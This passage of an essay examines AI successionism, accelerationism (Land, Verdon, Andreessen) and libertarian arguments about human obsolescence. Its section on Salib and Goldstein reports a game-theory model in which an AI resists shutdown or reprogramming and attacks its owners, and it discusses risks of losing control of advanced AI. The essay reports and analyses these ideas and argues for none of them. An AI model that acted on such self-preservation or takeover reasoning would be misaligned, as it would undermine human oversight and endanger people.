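He sets two conditions for a worthy successor. It must be conscious, which rules out a machine that fills the galaxy but feels nothing. It must also keep producing new powers, a process he calls autopoiesis, the biologists' term for self-making. A machine that felt endless bliss but never developed would therefore not qualify.

The best argument for this view starts from most people's belief that a person's death is worse than a snail's, which they explain by pointing to the person's richer mind. If richer minds matter more, then a mind as far above ours as ours is above a snail's should matter more than ours, and anyone who disagrees needs to explain why. One explanation is that some level of mind is enough for full moral standing, and intelligence beyond that level adds nothing. This seems to be the ordinary view, since nobody gives a chess champion two votes or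 thinks a slow learner's life counts for less.

Faggella's conditions are also hard to apply in practice, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. He does not consider every succession a success. In a January interview in *AI After Us*, he and Wright (2026) discussed which succession scenarios to avoid and whether AI would have any use for people.

His guests interpret the phrase in different ways. According to Faggella's *Martin Rees*, the astronomer sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new, designed form of intelligence, much as Sutton does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the phrase a meaning that many opponents of succession could accept, because it doesn't involve humans handing over to AI. According to Faggella's *Joe Carlsmith*, the successor is a wiser civilisation, and AI is a set of tools that helps people become clearer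 thinkers and better philosophers.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

The most famous argument about AI heirs took place at a birthday party. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is said to have accused Elon Musk of speciesism, the fault of giving a being less moral weight only because of its species. (Musk's own pronunciation has come down in print as "specieist".)

Reports differ on when Larry Page and Elon Musk had this argument. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which relies on The New York Times, says it took place in front of other guests during a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday in the Napa Valley in 2015. According to the Times, Page expected humans to merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* follows Walter Isaacson's biography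 of Musk, which places the argument at a birthday party in 2013. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) reproduces a Business Insider article in which Musk answers, "Well, yes, I am pro-human".

Musk has since told the story under oath. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on 28 April 2026 he testified, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'." He was suing OpenAI, the ChatGPT developer he co-founded in 2015 and left in 2018, and seeking more than $150 billion from it and Microsoft, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. He therefore had a large interest in how the jury understood that mission.

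Musk was already telling this story the year before he sued, when he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI grew out of late-night talks at Page's house in Palo Alto (Fortune, 2023). He said Page had wanted "digital super-intelligence" as soon as possible and had not taken safety seriously enough.

The physicist Max Tegmark gives another account in his book *Life 3.0*. The wording here is third-hand, taken from *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Slashdot's summary of a Wall Street Journal essay that draws on the book. In this version, Page argued passionately that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. The summary dates the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out, but this may be a mistake and the conversation may have taken place at the earlier party.

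Taken together, the reports make it likely that Page said something close to this, but they are much weaker evidence of what he believes. None of them comes from Page, several go back to Musk, and a remark in a heated argument at a party is not a considered position. If the reports are accurate, Page combined descent with selection, since he thought that digital minds were the natural next step and that the best minds should be left to win. A later section discusses whether preferring humans is a prejudice like racism.

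Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks with memory, has described his view in public talks and interviews. He expects AIs to spread into space, where most of the matter and energy is, and to be interested mainly in one another. He doesn't expect humans to remain the pinnacle of creation, and he finds this acceptable, even beautiful, because he sees people as a small part of a universe that is growing more complex. This is more a consolation than an argument, since a universe could become more miserable as it grows more complex.

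### Where they disagree

These writers would not all support the same policy, though they are often grouped together. Page was in a hurry, if Musk is right. Moravec's pension scheme depends on a slower pace, because voters would have to get the taxes and built-in laws in place before the companies became clever enough to talk them out of it. Faggella uses a three-by-three matrix, described by Wood and Chace in *The Political Singularity*, to sort people by the future they want and, independently, by the methods they would use to get there. Someone can hope for a posthuman future and still want to approach it slowly under regulation. That seems the sensible combination on Faggella's own conditions, since a race could easily end with a successor whose consciousness nobody had managed to check.

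Moravec, Sutton and Faggella also differ on what happens to people. Moravec expected humans to live comfortably on Earth for as long as their defences held. Sutton has asked both for voluntary change and for an end to resistance. Faggella's definition concerns the successor's qualities, so a machine could meet it even if no humans were still alive. A separate principle would be needed to require human survival.

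They disagree most deeply over what would make an heir worthy. A machine civilisation might inherit all of human culture, outcompete every rival and settle a thousand star systems, yet have no experiences at all. By Hanson's criteria it would be a splendid descendant, provided it did little harm to others along the way. Moravec expected machines to become conscious, but he treated selection as the final test, which this civilisation would have passed. Sutton praises designed minds for what they can understand and build, not for any capacity to feel. Rees and Faggella would refuse to step aside for this civilisation, and they can say the wrong heir won because they judge it by something other than its success.

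## The view that market competition should choose the future

Faggella and Rees would judge a successor to humanity by its qualities, such as whether it is conscious. Other writers would leave the choice to market competition, because they think no person or committee knows enough to make it. Their reasoning comes from an economist's account of how prices work. By 2022, some people who shared this reasoning were arguing that competition should continue even if the winners are no longer human.

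### Hayek on prices and rules

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist, spent much of his career arguing against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that planners can never have the facts they would need, because those facts are scattered among millions of people and many never appear in statistics. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle.

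Hayek's main example was tin. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, its price goes up. People then use less tin and turn to substitutes, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. Hayek's followers call this a spontaneous order, a pattern that arises from many people's actions without anyone planning it.

Hayek claimed only that nobody had yet designed an alternative to the price system that kept what even the market's opponents valued, such as the freedom to choose one's own pursuits. He denied that the system had miraculously grown up as the one best suited to modern civilisation. He thought people had stumbled on it, and that without it they might have developed something like the "state" of the termites.

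The argument assumes that the buyers are people. Hayek asked how to use resources well "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". The price of tin reflects human wants because people have money to spend on it. If machines owned most of the wealth, prices would direct tin just as smoothly to wherever the machines wanted it. His reasoning therefore doesn't show that the result would suit people with nothing to spend.

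In later books, especially *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79) and *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek added a theory of cultural selection. Some groups happened to follow rules such as respecting property and keeping promises to strangers. Those groups prospered and grew, and others copied them, joined them or lost ground to them. Nobody had to understand why the rules worked, so Hayek distrusted reformers who would scrap a custom because they could see no purpose in it.

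This is a selection argument, but it does not treat survival as proof of value, which would make it social Darwinism. Hayek wrote in *The Fatal Conceit* that he did not think traditions were good just because they had survived, any more than he thought cockroaches had moral value. He also wanted the state to guarantee a minimum income to people who could not earn one in the market.

### The extropians

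In 1988 Max More, a British-born philosopher, and Tom Bell, later a law professor, started a magazine in California called *Extropy*. They had coined the word as the opposite of entropy, to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. More's early statement of extropian principles included spontaneous order, along with boundless expansion and self-transformation.

The extropians applied Hayek's idea to the human body and mind. If no board can plan the steel industry, it is hard to see how one could decide how long people should live or which new senses they should have. Individuals could try changes on themselves, and others could copy what worked. Max More wanted to live for centuries, so competition was still a means for particular people to get what they wanted. When he revised the extropian principles in the late 1990s, he replaced "spontaneous order" with the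 broader "open society".

Robin Hanson, who now argues that AIs are humanity's descendants, challenged this optimism in a 1994 essay in *Extropy*. He imagined that engineers could copy a human mind into a computer. Copies willing to work would multiply until wages fell to about the cost of running one more copy. Human workers, who need food and housing, could not live on that. People who owned capital might do very well, but most biological workers would lose their livelihoods even if everyone could choose freely at each stage.

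### Land's runaway capital

The British philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, dropped the theory's assumption that humans benefit. According to d'Ancona's *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, he has long believed that "capitalism is AI". In his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", Land called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. He wrote that this intelligence, whose enemy is humanity, "must assemble itself entirely from its enemy's resources" (reproduced in Triple Ampersand, 2025).

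D'Ancona finds in this a "near-mystical" idea of time, in which effects come before their causes. But readers can examine the mechanism without accepting the time travel, and Land explained it more plainly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). He starts from two kinds of feedback. A thermostat corrects every departure from a set temperature, which keeps the room stable. In a runaway process, each change brings on more of the same. In his account, commerce and industry reinforce each other in this second way. For example, a mill's profits buy looms, more looms make cheaper cloth, and cheaper cloth attracts new customers, who pay for still more looms.

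Land thinks this loop depends less and less on anything outside it. He writes that it "grows in order to grow" and that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." He doesn't promise that people will be better off, and has also written that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

Like Hayek, Land draws on the Austrian school of economics. His essay *Teleoplexy*, published by Urbanomic, opens by borrowing the idea of "roundaboutness" from the earlier Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. For example, a fisherman who stops fishing for a week to weave a net catches less now and more later. Land concludes that saving and technology are parts of one process, which he calls acceleration. Böhm-Bawerk's fisherman weaves the net because he wants more fish, but in Land's version the whole catch can go into making more nets, whether or not anyone eats.

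Capitalism has so far needed people both to do the work and to buy the goods. Machines may take over the work, and firms might trade mainly with one another, but Moravec's scenario of warehouses full of goods that people can't afford is just as plausible. A runaway process can also stop because it uses up what sustains it, as a fire does.

Land defends his theory partly through his definition of capital. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing accelerationism that would speed up technology and get rid of capitalism. Land answered that anything able to feed acceleration consistently must be capital, so their project was impossible. This definition assumes his conclusion and gives no evidence about whether a government could own the machines. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article in Lithuanian, fairly concludes that Land describes real tendencies of capitalism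 persuasively, but that contradictions in his philosophy give good reason to doubt that capital has gained the independence from human subjects that he celebrates.

His hostility to democracy, which a later section covers, is separate from his account of capital. A person could accept that account and still want voters to stop what it describes.

### Verdon's physics

According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022. Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. His newsletter set out the movement's theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which credits Land in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

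Verdon starts with "dissipative adaptation", a hypothesis by the physicist Jeremy England about how lifelike order can arise. Free energy is energy that can do work, and entropy is roughly a measure of how spread out energy and matter are. Living things take in free energy as food or sunlight and give off heat, which raises the entropy of their surroundings. Verdon claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy.

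The exponential comes from a theorem that the chemist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process run backwards:

*P*(forward) / *P*(backward) = e^(Δ*S*/*k*)

Δ*S* is the entropy produced and *k* is a constant of nature. Scrambling an egg produces a lot of entropy, so an egg is extremely unlikely to unscramble itself. But the theorem only compares the probabilities of scrambling and unscrambling, so it doesn't determine whether the cook scrambles the egg, boils it or puts it back in the fridge.

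England did try to say more about which outcomes to expect. In 2013 he derived the minimum heat that a self-replicating thing must give off, given how fast it grows and how durable it is. He estimated that a dividing gut bacterium gives off less than six times this minimum. A creature doesn't grow faster by giving off more heat than it must.

Dissipative adaptation concerns matter continually driven by an outside force, such as light or shaking. Such matter can drift into shapes that are good at absorbing work, because changes that happen while it absorbs a lot of work are hard to undo. The tendency holds only when other things are equal, since some shapes are much easier to reach than others. In 2021 England and colleagues reported that groups of small flapping robots settled into the movements that caused the least random jostling, which are not necessarily the movements that use the most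 energy.

None of this favours intelligence over fire. A candle gives off about 80 watts, roughly the same as a resting adult, and the Sun, which has no intelligence, puts out some twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Verdon's defenders could reply that a human body gives off thousands of times more heat per kilogram than the Sun does, and that intelligent beings can release energy that fire can't, such as the energy in uranium. Both points are true, and they make intelligence one possible way to produce more entropy. But matter doesn't automatically take the route that would produce the most entropy, which is why a tank of petrol can stand for years if nobody lights it.

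### From replication to capitalism

Verdon next argues that because more copies of a living thing consume more free energy, the universe favours whatever copies itself well, and that evolution is a special case of this principle. Natural selection doesn't need the principle and sometimes works against it, because organisms that use less energy often leave more descendants. Fish that settled in dark caves lost their eyes, which take a lot of energy to maintain, and bacterial spores can survive for years using almost no energy.

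Verdon treats intelligence as a faster kind of adaptation, since an animal that can spot patterns will find more food. This is true of some animals in some places, but a human brain uses about a fifth of a resting person's energy, and bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years without brains. Verdon also expects consciousness to appear once thinking reaches a certain scale, and claims that unconscious machines would lose to conscious ones.

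He then moves from organisms to companies and states, which he calls "meta-organisms". They compete for resources, and under capitalism the resources usually go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. He concludes that capitalism is "a form of intelligence" that finds energy and usefulness and uses them for growth. Hayek's example of tin users supports a modest version of this claim, because the users together solve a problem that none of them could solve alone.

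The meaning of "utility" changes during the argument. For a microbe, it means whatever helps the microbe persist. In a market, it means whatever somebody will pay for, and for a civilisation, Verdon uses it to mean whatever maintains or enlarges that civilisation. A cigarette company provides a lot of utility in the market sense but shortens its customers' lives. So a market could become better at finding utility in one sense while people got less of it in another.

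Verdon's argument against top-down control is stronger than his argument from physics. He argues that regulators work with crude models of a society too complex to predict, that information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top spreads to everything below. He thinks free experiment copes better with surprises, so people should use the market to find out what a new technology is good for. The record of planned economies in the twentieth century supports much of this.

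If society is too chaotic for anyone to predict what a regulation will do, Verdon cannot predict that civilisation will thrive without one either. He writes that an adaptive system outperforms a static one over a long enough time, but this assumes that the adaptive system survives that long. Trial and error works only if someone is left to learn from the error. When a bad restaurant closes, its rivals can learn from its failure, but a released pathogen could kill the people who would have learned from its release.

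He adds that officials would fail even if they could observe everything, because they must rely on models simple enough for humans to understand. This is an argument against human planners, so someone who wants a superintelligence to run the economy could accept all of it. Only Verdon's warning about corruption at the top would still count against that proposal.

### Fisher's theorem with people in it

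For his claim that variety keeps a system adaptable, Verdon relies on a theorem that the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In its simplest form, it applies to types that copy themselves exactly and whose fitness stays fixed:

change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose two groups of equal size have fitness 1.0 and 1.2. The mean is 1.10, and each group is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Dividing the variance by the mean gives the change in mean fitness, 0.01 / 1.10, or about 0.009, so the next generation's mean is about 1.109. Counting the copies gives the same answer, because the fitter group now makes up 54.5% of the population, which brings the mean to 1.109.

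Now let the slower group be people and the faster one software.

| Generation | People's share | Mean fitness | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.100 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 13.9% | 1.172 | 0.0048 |
| 25 | 1.0% | 1.198 | 0.0004 |
| 50 | 0.01% | 1.200 | 0.000004 |

With a fitness of 1.0, people replace themselves, so while there is room for everybody, their number stays constant and only their share of the population falls. But their number also falls if the available land and energy can support only sixteen billion beings, half of them people at the start, and shortage reduces both groups by the same proportion. Fewer than two million people remain after fifty generations and two remain after 125, although by Fisher's formula the population has improved in every generation.

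The last column shows another problem for Verdon. He wants competition because it keeps up variety, but selection uses variety up, and mean fitness stops rising when there is none left. Something else has to supply new types or protect the less fit ones. A more varied population is also not necessarily better off. Two equal groups with fitness 0.6 and 1.2 have nine times the variance of the first pair, and their mean rises much faster, from 0.9 to 1.0, but it is still below the 1.10 at which the first pair began.

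Fisher's full theorem is also narrower than Verdon's summary. It covers only variation that offspring inherit in a simple additive way, and only the change that selection itself produces while the surroundings stay the same. Surroundings in nature rarely stay the same, partly because competitors make them worse for each other. Trees in a forest, for example, grow tall to escape one another's shade, and end up with about the same light and much more trunk to maintain. Actual mean fitness can therefore stay level or fall under strong selection. The theorem is even harder to apply to companies or laws, because they do not have offspring in any clear sense, so nobody knows what numbers to put in.

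### The "will of the universe"

Verdon concludes that e/acc should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture ever more energy. Even if every earlier step in his argument were sound, he would still need a reason to want what physics makes likely. A commenter on the post imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nitrogen and phosphorus return to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about the chemistry, it doesn't justify refusing to treat her.

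Someone who likes much of Verdon's outlook made a similar objection in *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. The essay imagines AIs that rearrange all the atoms in the solar system into one intricate crystal, a highly improbable structure of no use to anybody. It also points out that thermodynamics may allow many futures, some much better for people than others, so an accelerationist still has to choose a direction.

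Verdon writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and describes himself as a post-humanist. One practical reason is that most free energy lies beyond Earth, and he thinks consciousness will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. That would justify sending machines there, but it doesn't require them to replace anyone on Earth. He may mean that people will move into machines, but he doesn't say what should happen to those who would rather not.

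Verdon also argues that if every species among our ancestors had feared new branches of the family, we would never have existed. We are glad to exist, but *Homo erectus* did not benefit from our existence, and if its members had been able to foresee us, they might have been right to be afraid. He expects that people will one day see attachment to the human form as they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Unlike that mistaken belief about astronomy, a preference for human beings involves no prediction that observations could refute.

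### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the movement's most widely read statement, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He lists Hayek, Land and the Beff Jezos account among his "patron saints". He uses Hayek's argument about knowledge to oppose central planning and calls the market a form of intelligence. He also adopts Land's "techno-capital machine" and writes, "We believe in competition, because we believe in evolution."

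Andreessen disagrees with Land about who benefits, and his view is the opposite of successionism. He writes that the machine "serves us" and "may be the most pro-human thing there is". People will "always be the masters of technology", and he hopes that abundance will let the human population grow to fifty billion or more. He also wants selection to operate "in the realm of ideas", where a bad idea or a badly run firm can disappear without anyone dying. The manifesto contains nothing like Spencer's praise for the deaths of people who could not keep up.

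Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, because markets create the wealth that pays for it. But he opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state", when they are meant to be useful, productive and proud.

That objection depends on there being useful work for people to do. Andreessen is confident that there always will be, because he believes that human wants have no limit and that properly free markets guarantee high employment at any level of technology. He points to 2019, when the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. But machines then still needed people for most tasks that involve judgement. If he is wrong, he has rejected the payment that people without wages would live on, and his argument would have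 to rely on the welfare system he approves of in general terms.

His claim that the machine serves people has the same weakness. Willing buyers and sellers both gain from a trade, and falling prices help everyone who has money to spend. These are good reasons to think that markets serve customers, but they do not show that people will remain the customers. Land denies that they will, and the manifesto uses his term for the machine without answering him.

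Andreessen also argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls preventing such an AI "a form of murder". He counts the people whom faster AI would save, but a full assessment would also have to count anyone it might kill, and he dismisses existential risk as one of the "bad ideas" that have demoralised society.

### What became of e/acc

Many of e/acc's supporters probably never believed the physics. FAI judged in January 2024 that most of them used the label simply to express their faith that AI would be a tool for humanity. The label also became something of a joke and a badge. According to a magazine profile of Land reposted in Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted "You cannot out-accelerate me". After Donald Trump won the US election of November 2024, investors looked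 forward to lighter regulation, and Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name.

An essay in the art journal e-flux (2025) considered whether accelerationism was dead. It acknowledged that supporters might claim to have won, since arguments about technology and change are now central to public life, but concluded that the movement was not dead. Andreessen's firm evidently thinks there is still an audience, since on 1 January 2026 it reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which they answer questions about the manifesto.

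Verdon went on to run Extropic, a company whose name recalls More's magazine. It designs chips that compute with random thermal noise, and hopes they will need far less energy than today's processors. More efficient chips could easily lead people to do so much more computing that total energy consumption rises, which would fit Verdon's wish for civilisation to consume more.

His public case has also become friendlier to people. By the time Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023, he was describing the goal as the growth of human civilisation, and in an interview that month with the podcaster Lex Fridman he warned against letting a few governments or companies control AI. He wants human civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. A civilisation made up entirely of machines could climb that scale just as well, so the word "human" does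 not by itself show that he has retreated from the *Notes*. To rule out a machine-only civilisation, Verdon would have to add that people must still be there to use the energy.

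## The libertarian case from property, contract and a minimal state

Verdon bases his case for open competition on a claim about where the universe is heading. A libertarian can reach much the same policy without any view about physics or evolution, by asking only whether anyone has violated someone else's rights. In *Libertarianism and Character*, the legal scholar Richard Epstein reduces the theory to three instructions: "respect individual autonomy, enforce property rights, respect private contract".

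### Nozick's entitlement theory

The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick defended these principles in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that people are entitled to what they justly acquired when nobody owned it, and to what a rightful owner chose to sell or give them. A principle of rectification deals with holdings gained by force or fraud. On his view, a holding is just if every step in its history was just, however unequal the result.

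His best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It starts from whatever distribution of wealth the reader thinks fair. Over a season, a million people each choose to pay Chamberlain an extra 25 cents to watch him, and he ends up with $250,000. The spectators have no complaint, because they preferred the game to the quarter. A government that wanted the old distribution back would have to keep interfering with what people do with their own money.

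Suppose a shop buys software that keeps its accounts for $20 a month, and its bookkeeper loses her job. She still owns everything she owned before, including her skills, and a state that banned the software would force the shop to keep buying her services.

The argument doesn't change if every other employer does the same. Nozick imagined a worker, Z, who must take a bad job or starve because of what everyone from A to Y has decided. He argued that Z still chooses voluntarily, provided the others acted within their rights. By the same reasoning, if each employer may decline to hire Z, all of them may. Humans could therefore become completely obsolete as workers without any violation of rights, and the state could not rightfully prevent it. Many readers will take this as a sign that something is wrong with the theory, though a right to remain in demand would give other people a duty to keep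 buying. Few would say that Victorian travellers had a duty to coachmen to keep using coaches instead of trains.

### Hanson's preference for law

Robin Hanson has applied a similar respect for property to what people should want from intelligent machines. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009), he reports that most of his students wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop after an AI conference would accept very capable robots, but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the larger point.

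Hanson asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want cheap goods, buyers for their skills and safety from theft and murder. They would not look for a nation of sickly people or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thought people should judge robots the same way while humans and robots are roughly equal in ability. He compared humans living among far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to, who have few skills to sell and so mostly need the locals to respect their property. Humans' savings would then buy "a comfortable if not central place for humans to watch it all in wonder".

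Hanson thus accepts human obsolescence in work, but he expects people to keep living on what they own. Unlike Nozick, he isn't a rights theorist, and in his 2009 argument he recommends law because he thinks it would work. Bryan Caplan, an economist who debated him that year, bet in an Econlib post (2009) that Hanson would favour maximising efficiency "no matter what". Caplan was describing an opponent, but the description fits Hanson's argument.

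He thinks the law would protect humans if robots also used it to keep the peace among themselves. Robbing a human would then weaken a rule that protects every robot. Compliance with the law is also easier to check than values, just as an auditor can more easily tell whether a firm paid its taxes than whether it cares about the public.

European settlers in North America enforced one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there, and the settlers' own property remained secure. Robots could likewise respect one another's property while taking what humans own, which is a serious reason to doubt Hanson's hope. His hope is more plausible if humans and robots own shares in the same companies, because it would then be hard to cancel the humans' shares without alarming the other shareholders.

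In a comment on the post, one reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. Hanson can partly answer this, because a law-abiding paperclip maker would have to buy its steel. But the same reader also worried about a single AI with all the power, and no one could enforce the law against it. Another reader pointed out that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other values too. This objection is good because relying on law instead of values still requires getting at least one value right, unless someone can make lawbreaking unprofitable for a machine much cleverer than the police.

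### Contract and property rights for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, propose a way for AIs to gain from peace with humans. Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that can plan strategically, have some power in the real world and pursue goals that conflict with people's.

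Under present law such an AI is a company's property. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would prefer a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, and so has a reason to switch the AI off or reprogram it. The AI has a reason to resist, because it could not achieve its goals after that. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Here is an example with made-up payoffs, the humans' first and the AI's second.

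| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Threats of punishment do little to deter the AI here, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. People could not credibly promise to honour that right as AIs grew more capable, and it would benefit the AI only at people's expense. A peace treaty would fail too, because no victim would be left to sue after a breach.

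They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for basic torts (wrongs such as injury or damage), as corporations already can. For example, an AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing time. Courts can enforce bargains of that size, and each one leaves both sides better off. If the prospect of many such deals adds 4 to each side's payoff from peace, the top left cell becomes 7, 7. Neither side then gains by attacking a peaceful partner, since that yields only 5.

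But the bottom right cell stays the same, so a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, getting 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable once both sides expect it, but something else has to create that expectation.

Peace also has to be worth more than what the stronger side could seize. In the made-up game, trade must add more than 2. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain by leaving less valuable tasks to them and spending its time on more valuable ones. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it explains why a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. It doesn't show that the surgeon gains more from hiring the typist than she would from taking the typist's property. If human work became worth less to AIs than the land and electricity people use, war would again be the AIs' better option in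 the model.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are "not a panacea". Another advantage, they say, is that an AI with wealth has something to lose, so courts could punish it for fraud or violence. They think AIs probably don't need political rights. The purpose of their proposal is to keep people alive, though it could sound like successionism. AIs that can trade and save might come to own most of the world through fair dealing, and under Nozick's theory their title would be as good as Chamberlain's.

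### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators have written part of the property argument into law, but for human owners of computers, not for AIs. Montana's governor signed the first such statute on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Its central rule, now in the Montana Code Annotated as *Right to compute* (2025), applies to government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes and infringe on rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

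The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) still permits plenty of regulation. It allows the government to act against fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres, among other things. It binds only state and local government, and a later legislature could repeal it. It also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk-management policy. The bill's original title mentioned "shutdown capabilities", but legislators dropped that requirement. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, which urges Michigan to pass a similar law, wrongly says that Montana's law includes the requirement.

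Preventing mass death would surely be a compelling interest, but it is unclear whether Montana could ban a machine to save jobs. The list of compelling interests omits employment but is open-ended, so a court would have to decide whether protecting jobs was an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public".

Right-to-compute laws have spread more slowly than their supporters hoped. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that Montana's text nearly matches a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that drafts legislation for states to copy, and that a measure in Idaho died in committee. Critics feared that such laws would mainly help large corporations escape local regulation. In New Hampshire, the House killed a proposed constitutional amendment on 7 January 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's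 *New Hampshire General Court Constitutional Amendment 6* (2026). The House passed an ordinary bill in March, but the Senate sent it for further study on 14 May, as the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) records. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* had said the bill would make New Hampshire the second state, after Montana, with such a law. Ohio's version has left committee but still needs a vote of the full House, according to the Ohio House's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*.

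### "Enough and as good"

Nozick's theory also limits property rights, and these limits matter more when people can't sell their work. He took the main one from John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who thought people come to own unowned land by working it, at least where "enough, and as good" remains for others. Nozick weakened this condition, known as the Lockean proviso. In his version, taking something out of common use is unjust if it leaves others worse off than if they could still use it freely. For example, someone who takes the only waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for a drink.

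On this reading, a robot factory differs from a waterhole because its builder adds something to the world. Nozick similarly argued that a researcher who invents a drug and refuses to sell it cheaply leaves patients no worse off than if he had never invented it. He also explicitly did not count the harm that a newcomer does to an existing seller by competing with the same goods.

If nobody owned the land, the bookkeeper could fish, gather firewood and plant potatoes. She can't fall back on these because the riverbank, the wood and the field all have owners. While people would pay for her work, the wealth that private property helps to create more than made up for this. If nobody will pay her or help her, she may be worse off than a forager, and the proviso then gives her a claim against the owners of land and other natural resources. Those owners may include robot companies, but her claim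 comes from their ownership of natural resources, not of machines.

The claim would not be worth much, because a forager's living is a low standard. Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka set a higher one. They accept that people own themselves but hold that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources, a view close to the young Spencer's. On their view, anyone who takes more than a fair share owes the others compensation. If machines made good sites and energy more valuable, this compensation would rise, so people without jobs would receive some of the gains from the machines.

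Another difficulty is that AI companies trained their models on huge quantities of writing and pictures, often without asking the people who made them. If this violated those people's property rights, Nozick's principle of rectification requires a remedy. Libertarians disagree about whether anyone can own a pattern of words, so they will disagree about this case too. Nozick conceded that correcting large past injustices might temporarily require more than a minimal state.

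### Risking other people's lives

Owning a machine doesn't entitle someone to endanger the neighbours with it, but it is hard to say how much danger is too much. Some risks violate rights even when nobody is hurt, as when a man plays Russian roulette on strangers, but if every risk did, nobody could drive a car. Nozick admitted that the natural-rights tradition offered little help in choosing a threshold.

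He considered letting people take risks with others as long as they paid for any damage. This fails when someone dies, since no payment can compensate the victim, and it ignores the fear felt by everyone at risk. So he allowed people to forbid some dangerous acts in advance. They owe nothing to the man with the revolver, but if they stop an epileptic from driving, they owe him compensation for the disadvantage, because driving is an ordinary and important part of life.

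A company that builds an AI with a real chance of killing everyone looks much more like the man with the revolver. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, whose average estimate was about a 19% chance that people lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad. AI researchers may be poor forecasters of catastrophe, and the average hides wide disagreement. But even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which no company could insure. A developer can reply that the true risk is negligible, and rights theory can't settle that factual dispute, though it can settle whose consent counts. Customers may accept a danger to themselves, but not on behalf of people who have never used the product.

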